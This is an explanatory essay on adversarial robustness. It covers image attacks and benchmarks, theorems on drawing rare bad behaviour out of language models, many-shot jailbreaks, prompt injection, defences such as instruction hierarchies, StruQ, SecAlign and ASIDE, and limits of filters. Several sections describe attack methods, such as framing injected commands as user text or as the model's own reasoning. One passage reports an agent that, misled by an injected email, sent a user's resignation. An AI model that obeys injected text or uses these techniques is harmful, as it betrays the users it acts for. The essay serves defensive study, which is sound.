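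Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation. The common recipe for CIFAR-10 changes each image in ten steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the error, then limits the total change to that value to 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a round of this training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

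Training on altered inputs makes a network more resistant to attack only if the training searches for harmful changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random changes of the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%.

The model learns to resist the attacks that the search finds, so a weak search can make the model look more robust than it is. Fast versions of adversarial training reduce computation by searching less, but they sometimes collapse partway through training. The network keeps resisting the weak attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger ones, and the training error does not show this. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong fast method avoided collapse in only half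 of its runs. With an added safeguard, it avoided collapse in all four, and a small network reached 50.45% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

Resistance to one kind of attack also carries over only partly to other kinds. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs covered with geometric patterns, and the networks coped with patterns of other shapes but not with new colours. This limitation matters more for chatbots, whose trainers cannot anticipate every type of input, than for the image benchmark, where the set S is fixed in advance.

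### Where the image benchmark stands

The usual benchmark applies AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and allows each colour value in an image to change by up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from a public ranking with the best ordinary ones. The table gives its figures for the most robust model on each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

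| Images and allowed change | Most robust model: attacked images | Same model: ordinary images | Best ordinary model: ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All three records date from 2024, when *MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, added a small correction to networks that others had already trained. The correction replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which blocks many of the slight variations that attacks exploit. On CIFAR-10, this raised the record from 73.71%, set earlier that year by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) still described the problem as unsolved on this "toy" collection.

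Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far more computation could take the existing method. They trained networks of many sizes on many amounts of generated data and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record-setting network had used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the trend nearly a billionfold. It also assumes that methods stay the same, and the correction by Amini and colleagues has since improved on that network at almost no extra cost. The forecast is better evidence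 that scaling this recipe is impractical than that 90% is a true ceiling.

Human accuracy turned out to have a similar limit. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. In many of the images the three missed, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like something else. The team used the human answers and GPT-4's to judge 727 images invalid. With those removed, the network's accuracy was 79.49% and the human estimate was 96.46%. Three researchers are a small sample, and human accuracy could be lower against attacks designed for human eyes, since these attacks targeted the network.

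### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Robust models so far are less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points between robust models and ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Among all the pairs he could match, the robust model was more accurate in only two, by at most 0.4 points.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) shows that the conflict can be unavoidable. In its example, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot reverse it. Many weak features, like those of the panda detector, together predict the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can reverse them all. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better, it has to let the weak features overrule the strong one when the strong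 one is wrong, which lets the attacker control its answer by reversing the weak features. The paper proves that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy in this setting is at most 19% accurate under attack.

The proof depends on the robust evidence being wrong some of the time. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues questioned whether this applies to images. They measured the distance between images of different classes in several standard collections, including CIFAR-10, and found that even the closest pairs were usually several times farther apart than the change an attacker is allowed to make. As in Pal and colleagues' argument, a robust classifier is possible when the gaps between classes are larger than 2ε. Here, that classifier gives every point the label of the nearest class. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current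 training methods and is not inherent in the data.

The measurements cover only the images in the collections, but applying the rule requires knowing where all other images of each class lie. A program that labels a new photograph by its nearest neighbour among the training images is not very accurate, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. The argument therefore makes it plausible that a model can be both accurate and robust, but it does not provide a way to learn one.

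Recent experiments fit this view better than a fixed trade-off. Wu and colleagues trained models with a setting, β, that controls how much weight robustness gets. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, as expected under a trade-off, but accuracy under attack peaked at β = 3 and then fell too. A larger network and five times as much training raised accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76% on ordinary images and from 71.31% to 74.97% on attacked ones. Gains in both would have been impossible if these models had already reached an inherent limit.

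Much of the observed trade-off on CIFAR-10 therefore probably reflects training methods that are still far from producing the best possible model. A real conflict remains in cases like the altered horse, where the benchmark counts only "horse" as correct even after the picture has stopped looking like one. A perfect score would require labels that people disagree with, which explains roughly the ten points between the human estimate and 100%. The other fifteen points, between today's record and the human estimate, are robustness that people have and current training methods have not achieved.

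## Why unlikely behaviour in a language model can be drawn out

Chat models share the weaknesses of other neural networks and have another that comes from how they produce text. A model that almost never insults its users still gives every insult some small probability, and a user can raise that probability by choosing the text that comes before it. In one mathematical description of trained models, making a behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to bring it out. Real models fit this description only partly, and some kinds of training make them harder to steer with a prompt.

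### Rare text is still possible text

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score, which can be any finite number. A formula called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z_V of the V tokens into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)).

A language model calculates each token's probability from the exponential of its score. Exponentials are always above zero, so, apart from rounding in the computer, every token, and therefore every reply, has a probability above zero after any prompt. Suppose that after a forbidden request the token "Sorry" scores 10 points more than "Sure", and all other tokens score far lower. "Sure" then has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. More training might widen the gap to 20 points and lower that probability to about 1 in 485 million, but only an infinite gap would make it zero.

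That alone is not much of a threat. A reply with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ will never appear in practice, and asking repeatedly helps an attacker only with replies that are much more likely than that.

Many services also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. Both set the probability of all other tokens to zero, so some replies to a given prompt are impossible. But the cut-off applies to the probabilities that the prompt produces, so a different prompt that raises the probability of "Sure" to 1 in 5 puts that token back in the set.

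Code can also ban certain tokens or raise the scores of safe replies, as Xu and colleagues describe. A paraphrase gets around a token ban, just as it gets around a list of banned words.

### A prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out how far a prompt can raise the probability of unwanted behaviour. They describe a trained model P as a mixture of two sources of text:

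P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

P₊ is the well-behaved part of the model, P₋ is the badly behaved part, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Each sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. The average score of sentences from P₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

A prompt s then acts as evidence about which part is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad part after the prompt are

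α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

If the prompt consists of abuse, which P₋ produces often and P₊ hardly ever, the second factor is large, and the model continues mostly as P₋ would. The theorem assumes that each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than β nats of evidence, however many sentences came before. One nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Then, for any small ε, there is a prompt of

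(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

The important term is ln(1/α), because it grows slowly as α shrinks. The table shows the weight of the bad part when each sentence adds exactly one nat.

| Sentences in the prompt | Bad part starts at one in a million | Bad part starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
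| 7 | 0.11% | 0.00011% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.12% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 28 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

About 14 sentences bring the one-in-a-million part to even odds, and making it a thousand times rarer adds only about 7 more. The bad part's weight also rises abruptly, from 2% after ten sentences to 98% after eighteen in the middle column, so a tester who stops at ten would see little sign of it.

The same arithmetic applies to some common defences. A system prompt that asks for politeness is evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh, so the guaranteed prompt length grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. The model's own polite refusals also count as evidence for P₊, so an attacker needs more text in a conversation than in a single message. If an operator draws n replies and delivers the best one, the attacker needs ln(n)/β more sentences. Choosing the best of 1,000 replies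 therefore adds 7 sentences, the same as making the bad part a thousand times rarer.

The proof builds the prompt by sampling from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model, on disagreeable statements and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Text from the copy turned the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, and the default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Finding a bad prompt therefore took little effort in this case, at least for someone able to train a copy of the model.

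Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before its training in good behaviour. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to evoke, because each bad sentence becomes stronger evidence. At five nats per sentence, the one-in-a-billion part reaches even odds after about four sentences.

The guarantee covers only the next sentence, and the bad part can supply only what the model has learned. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, but a model that has been made willing to give a recipe for a poison may not know one that works.

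### What preference training leaves in place

Developers usually teach a model to refuse through preference training, which rewards replies that people judge to be better. The standard version also penalises the model for moving away from the model it started as, so that it does not lose its general abilities. The best solution to this combined objective is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ),

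where x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. The exponential is never zero, so any reply the old model could give remains possible. If refusing earns 10λ more reward than a harmful reply does, training makes the harmful reply about 22,000 times less likely relative to the refusal.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, derived a limit on this kind of training. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is the subject of the request, and a query, which is its wording. The attacker can change only the query. For example, a plain question about picking locks has the same concept as that question placed inside a story or followed by a string of nonsense.

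The theorem assumes that, for each concept, the model chooses among a finite number of meaningful replies, some harmful and some safe. Each prompt then produces a list of probabilities, one for each reply, that add up to 1. A list is in the "harmful zone" if the total probability of the harmful replies is at least a chosen threshold, and in the "safety zone" otherwise. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the plain request or some rewording of it produces a list in the harmful zone.

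As with the theorem for images, the proof compares volumes. The farther a rewording can move the list, the smaller the part of the safety zone from which it cannot reach the harmful zone. The bound is weak if training has concentrated the model's behaviour in a small region deep inside the safety zone. The theorem also assumes that rewording can move the list a certain distance towards the harmful zone. Whether this assumption holds for a particular model is an empirical question, and much of the dispute about jailbreaks is over the answer.

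Su and colleagues propose changing the penalty so that, for a harmful request, it compares the new model with the old model's response to a safe version of the request. The penalty then no longer pulls the new model towards harmful replies. They report that this improved safety against every attack they tried without making the model less helpful. But the old model gives harmful replies some probability even after a safe prompt, so the change makes them rarer without eliminating them. Su and colleagues also cite earlier research that jailbroke open models by adjusting only the sampling settings.

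### Whether real models behave like mixtures

Any model can be described as a mixture of two parts by sorting its training texts into two groups, so the description alone assumes little. The theorem depends on the two parts staying distinct, and the bad part staying bad, as the prompt gets longer.

Many-shot jailbreaking offers a way to test this. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with forbidden requests, then adds a real request. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used Bayes' rule to derive a formula for how a model's behaviour should change with the number of examples. They tested it on seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The formula fitted about as well as three others that assume no mixture, so they concluded that the mixture is compatible with the data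 but unproven. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought it out.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a model of similar size up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in the voice of, for example, a narcissist. The probability that the model answered in the same voice followed the S-shaped curve that the mixture predicts. Their formula also predicted how many examples would make the model switch to that voice, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed numbers.

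However, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, so one nat per sentence overstates how much evidence an attacker can supply in a long prompt. If the first sentence supplies one nat and the total grows with the square root of the number of sentences, a one-in-a-million part needs about 190 sentences to reach even odds instead of 14, and a one-in-a-billion part needs about 430 instead of 21. Rarity then gives more protection than in the original calculation, though the attack still works eventually.

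Wolf and colleagues suggested that methods which intervene while the model runs might help. One such method, activation steering, adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values to push it towards or away from a behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering away from a persona shifted the whole curve, so that the model needed more examples before it adopted the persona. With many examples, the model still adopted it almost every time at every steering strength they analysed. On this evidence, steering away from a behaviour has the same effect as a smaller α.

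Other results fit the simple picture less well. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, using short personality descriptions unrelated to safety. On Llama 2 7B, a description of a conscientious person raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, raised another's by only 4 points and left a third's unchanged. If a system prompt contributed a fixed amount of evidence, it should change the odds for all three attacks by a similar factor. The models were old and small, but an operator who gives an assistant a personality may change its resistance to attacks without knowing it, and a test run without that system prompt would miss the change.

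*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) explains jailbreaks without treating the model as a mixture. It looks for directions in which a small change to the model's numerical representation of a prompt turns a refusal into an answer, while the model still represents the request as harmful. Adding tokens to the prompt can expose more such directions, much as extra pixels give an attacker more values to change in an image. This explanation fits the automatically generated strings that Zou and colleagues used, which do not read like anything a badly behaved speaker would say. Both explanations can be right, for different attacks.

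### Whether a model can learn to discount the evidence

A bad sentence is evidence for P₋ only if P₊ would be unlikely to produce it. If the model is trained on many attacks, each followed by a refusal, P₊ learns to predict long runs of bad text and then a refusal, so each further bad sentence adds less evidence. Whether a long enough prompt still succeeds depends on how fast the added evidence shrinks. If the nth sentence adds 1/√n nats, the total grows without limit and the prompt eventually succeeds. If it adds 1/n² nats, the total never exceeds 1.65 nats, which would raise the weight of P₋ from one in a million to only about five in a million.

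Early results suggested that training could not change this rate. According to Schaeffer, one of the researchers who introduced many-shot jailbreaking in 2024, fine-tuning increased the number of examples an attack needed but left the rate the same. Modifying the prompt before the model received it worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that ended in a proper response. On three of four test sets, adding more examples to the attack prompt no longer made the bad reply more likely. Two of the four sets came from sources they had not used in training. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model often produced the bad reply and the fine-tuned one almost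 never did. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original, so the improvement did not come from a general increase in refusals.

On the fourth set the trend weakened but did not disappear. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that an attack there would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Meta released the model with a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens, so such an attack would fit, although they described it as four times the window. The training and the tests also used the same kind of attack, so a model trained on long runs of bad examples may still fail against a new kind.

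### Context limits and reasoning

A limit on prompt length helps only if evidence builds up slowly. At one nat per sentence, 14 sentences are enough to bring out a one-in-a-million part, and they fit into almost any message box. If evidence instead grows with the square root of the number of sentences, a total limit of 20 sentences holds users to about 4.5 nats, which raises a one-in-a-million part to only about one in 11,000. But a window of 100,000 tokens holds about 5,000 sentences, enough under the same assumption to bring out a part that starts at one in 10³⁰. Shortening the window would also make the model less useful for reading contracts or code.

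Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and neither theorem shows how much this helps. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, the reasoning is more text in the context, so it should strengthen whichever part produced its opening. Reasoning that starts by noting that the request looks manipulative makes a refusal more likely, as an earlier refusal in the conversation would, while reasoning that starts by accepting the attacker's premise makes compliance more likely.

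Reasoning might also do something the mixture leaves out, such as checking a request's purpose regardless of its style. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) proposes a defence of this kind. But the reasoning is also the output of a probabilistic layer, and attackers can target it. A survey of jailbreaking, *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), cites an attack that hijacks the safety reasoning of several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1. These models are old, and newer ones may reason more reliably about manipulation. Even so, the misleading hints in *Seirênes* lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on maths problems, where the model only had to find the right answer and had no conflicting instructions to weigh.

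## Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model continues whatever text comes before it, and in a prompt injection an outsider wrote part of that text. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers found a complete remedy for, but that remedy depends on a separation between instructions and data that language models lack.

### How databases stopped SQL injection

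Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a school website lets pupils look up a grade by typing a name. A careless program builds the command by joining pieces of text:

SELECT grade FROM pupils WHERE name = 'Ada'

Here "Ada" is whatever the visitor typed, and only the quotation marks separate it from the command. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the entry as part of the command. The altered command might return every pupil's grade or delete the table.

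A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the value separately. The program first sends the command with a gap in it:

SELECT grade FROM pupils WHERE name = ?

The database parses this, which means it works out the structure: read the grade column and keep the rows whose name equals one value. The program supplies the value only after this step, so the value can fill the gap but can't change the structure. If a visitor types a string full of SQL commands, the database searches for a pupil whose name is that string and finds none. The method doesn't have to recognise attacks, so it also stops those that nobody has thought of yet.

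*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives an older example of the same flaw. Early payphones sent control signals over the line that carried the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone. Moving the control signals to a separate channel stopped this. SQL injection took longer to fade because web developers were slow to adopt the fix. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

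### What a language model receives

A chat service puts special tokens, called role markers, around each message to show whether it is the system prompt, the user's message or the output of a tool, such as a web page. Penman (2026) notes in *Semantic Overlays* that attackers cannot forge these markers if the service keeps the tokens out of the message text.

Role markers are meant to separate instructions from data, as a parameterised query does, but no parser enforces the boundary. The network receives the markers in the same sequence as all the other tokens and computes the next token from the whole sequence. Training can teach a model to seldom obey text inside a tool marker, but the marker is still only one piece of evidence about who wrote the text, and the wording is another.

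In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal values. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then put real user messages inside tool markers. In four open models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76–88% that this text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

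The classifier's score also predicted whether an attack would work. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages, framing it in 212 different ways. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the framings that scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time with those that scored highest.

Imitating the model's own reasoning worked even better. Adding invented reasoning to a plain injected command raised the success rate from at most 2% in most of the models to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, rewriting the invented reasoning in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is the strongest evidence that style itself matters, since the markers and the argument stayed the same.

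### Two official assessments

In an article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that a database handles commands differently from values, whereas a language model only ever predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

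That explains why there is no built-in guarantee, but it doesn't prove that models must keep failing. A next-token predictor might learn to tell instructions from data very well, just as models have learned arithmetic.

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. His main recommendations are:

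- Limit what the system can do with deterministic controls. When a model processes text from some party, its permissions should drop to that party's level.
- Mark outside text as data, which makes attacks harder, but don't rely on lists of banned phrases or on products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.
- Log tool use and look into failed calls, because attackers usually need several tries.
- If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, consider not using a language model for it.

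OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) followed on 22 December. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI was promoting Atlas at the time.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on improving the model. It trained another model to attack the agent, let the attacker test each injection in a simulator, and gave it the agent's private reasoning as feedback. In one attack, the agent came across a malicious email while preparing an out-of-office reply and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against such attacks and uses the attacks to improve the safeguards around it. It advises users to keep the agent logged out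 of accounts it doesn't need, check confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow tasks.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that prevention can never be perfect in models of the usual design. Their model receives a trusted instruction s followed by untrusted text u. The same function converts every token in s and u into a list of numbers, its embedding. C(s, u) denotes the probabilities of the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse, use a tool or write to memory.

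They call the model's control "semantic-faithful" if

C(s, u) = C(s, u′) whenever u and u′ have the same meaning.

The content of a request may affect these decisions, but its encoding should not. A model violates this condition when the nonsense strings found by Zou and colleagues, which add no meaning to a harmful request, turn its refusal into compliance.

The theorem has three premises. First, untrusted text affects the values from which the model computes its control decisions. Second, the model can infer where text came from only from internal values that trusted and untrusted text share. Third, each meaning has a vast or infinite number of encodings, but the model learns to treat them alike from only a finite amount of training. If all three hold, no mechanism working entirely inside the model can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

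The second premise rests on a standard formula. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate when guessing the source from an internal value is

½ · (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce the same distribution of values and 1 if their values never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. A word such as "the" has the same embedding in both kinds of text, so embeddings alone cannot always reveal the source. For values deeper in the network, which also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume that the two distributions overlap.

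The main step of the proof shows that correct behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on every encoding. However many encodings the training covers, it leaves out some encoding u*, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat u* like the others.

This is true, but it doesn't follow that the model *fails* on u*, as the written proof concludes. A network trained on a finite number of sums might add every pair of numbers correctly, even though its training examples could never prove it. The argument therefore shows that finite training gives no guarantee, but not that every such model has a failing input or that nobody could establish its behaviour by analysing the weights.

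The experiments don't fill this gap. Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small open models, and both models refused every time. The injected text changed only the length and wording of the replies, which the team acknowledges does not violate its definition.

The definition also doesn't cover whose instructions the model follows, which is much of what makes prompt injection dangerous. A model that forwards the user's mail whenever a web page contains an instruction to do so, whatever the wording, has perfectly semantic-faithful control, because the encoding doesn't affect its behavior.

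The theorem doesn't apply to three kinds of design:

- Separate networks process trusted and untrusted text and exchange information only through a restricted interface.
- Fixed rules inside the network prevent untrusted tokens from influencing the computation of control decisions.
- A program outside the model makes the control decisions.

Pant and colleagues also exempt networks that attach an unforgeable source label to every token and preserve it through all layers.

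### Teaching models to rank their sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that agrees with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales assistant should switch to Spanish if the user asks, but it should ignore or refuse an order to sell a car for $1.

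To teach a model to follow instructions by rank, "The Instruction Hierarchy" split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer the whole request. When instructions conflicted, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

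OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini, and developers now commonly train models to rank roles. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. The ranking still depends on the model recognising who is speaking. Three GPT-5 models resisted at least 96% of plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks, but the invented reasoning used by Ye and colleagues succeeded against them 17–52% of the time. Training also makes models rely on the labels, so, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out, a program that mislabels outside text gives it undue authority.

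StruQ imitates the parameterised query more closely. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a program removes any imitations of its reserved markers from the data before using the real markers to join the two. Chen and colleagues trained a model to ignore extra instructions in the data, using examples that contained them.

StruQ trains a model only on the right reply, while *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) also uses the wrong one. Each training example contains an injected instruction, a reply to the real instruction and a reply to the injected one, and training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. Meta later released an improved version, Meta-SecAlign.

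All three stopped nearly all simple, prewritten attacks. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues then used SecAlign's weights to attack it. They searched for tokens that made the network's attention, which determines how much each earlier token counts, focus on the injected instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a search that adapted its attacks to Meta-SecAlign.

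| Defence | Success of simple attacks | Success of a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Under 2% | 58%, with the token search of Zou and colleagues |
| SecAlign | 0% | 57% on Llama 3 and 75% on Mistral, with the attention-based search |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96%, with the adaptive search |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The searches against StruQ and SecAlign also required the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed commercial model.

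Attackers without access to the model's weights did much less well. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), six adaptive attacks of this kind beat Meta-SecAlign on average 5% of the time on one small model and 12.5% on another. But an unfamiliar type of document can weaken the defence even against simple attacks. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 45% of the time on a set of questions about research papers.

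### Building the label into the network

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the embeddings of data tokens. Their method splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a), a rotation by 90 degrees, while instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The word "delete" therefore enters the network as one list of numbers in an instruction and as another in a document, and nothing written in the document can change which list is used.

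Six open models were trained on ordinary instructions, without any attacks. The separation test placed an unrelated request either among the instructions, where the model should carry it out, or in the data, where it should not. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of models that used only markers and a prompt. The average success rate of injection attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

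Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for, but its results show that a model can have a reliable label for instructions and data and still often fail to act on it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the first layer, but injections on the second of those attack sets still succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without ASIDE's rotation.

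Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which the application knew the role of every token in advance. Penman later found three defects in the test program they used for another benchmark, Tensor Trust, so ASIDE's Tensor Trust figures are less certain.

Penman's own method keeps the model's weights fixed and adds small trained components that adjust its internal values wherever the application has marked text as untrusted. On one benchmark, this cut the success rate of simple attacks from 99.0% to 0.5%. An attacker with access to the weights still succeeded on 72% of 50 test items. Adversarial training of the added components reduced this to 14%. The attacker couldn't remove the mark but could choose text that changed how the network responded to the mark.

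### When the task is to do what a document says

Suppose a model could always identify the source of each word and never followed instructions in text labelled as data. This would be close to ideal for translation or summarising, because nothing in the document should change the task. But many other tasks require the model to act on what it reads. *DefenseComposer* (2026) includes a harmless test task in which the user tells an agent to read a file of landlord's notices and "follow the instructions precisely", so an agent that ignored every instruction in the file would fail the task.

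Wallace and colleagues recognised that a web page may contain an instruction the user needs the model to follow, such as "click here" for a basketball score. They nevertheless trained their model never to follow instructions found while browsing or using tools, and listed this rule as something to refine.

A label identifies the source of a request, but the right response also depends on what the user wanted and whether the request is genuine. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay this month's invoices, and an email from a supplier gives a new bank account. The agent may correctly label the email as outside data and still not know whether to use the new account. Even without a command, the email could redirect the payment by falsely stating that the old account has closed.

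A parameterised query wouldn't solve this problem either. It prevents an account number from being run as a command, but it would store a fraudster's number just as it would the supplier's. The query is safe from injection because a programmer chose the command before any outside data arrived, whereas the manager has left part of that choice to the agent.

Following OpenAI's advice to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" leaves the agent less to decide. Ordinary code can go further and block payments to new accounts, but then the agent can't pay a supplier that really has changed banks. Someone has to confirm the change another way, for example by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

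## What filters around a model cannot catch

Operators who cannot rely on a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore injected instructions often put filters around it. Most filters block text they judge harmful, and some rewrite it instead. There are four recent arguments that filters can never catch everything. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no attack through, so each argument must include some requirement that filters let harmless text through.

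### A request locked inside an ordinary prompt

Every prompt passes through the input filter, so operators usually make the filter much smaller than the model to save time and money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models this difference in computing power lets harmful prompts through. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

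Suppose a prison guard has one minute to check each letter. A sender puts a message in a box whose lock closes instantly but takes an hour to open, so the prisoner has time to read it and the guard doesn't. The guard could still confiscate every locked box, so the sender also has to make the box look like an ordinary letter. The proof constructs a prompt that the model has time to decode but the filter doesn't, and that the filter can't distinguish from an ordinary prompt.

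The lock is a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. The puzzle consists of three numbers, r, t and n, where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this with each result, for t squarings in total. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. The answer is the remainder when r raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by n. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can compute this faster by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

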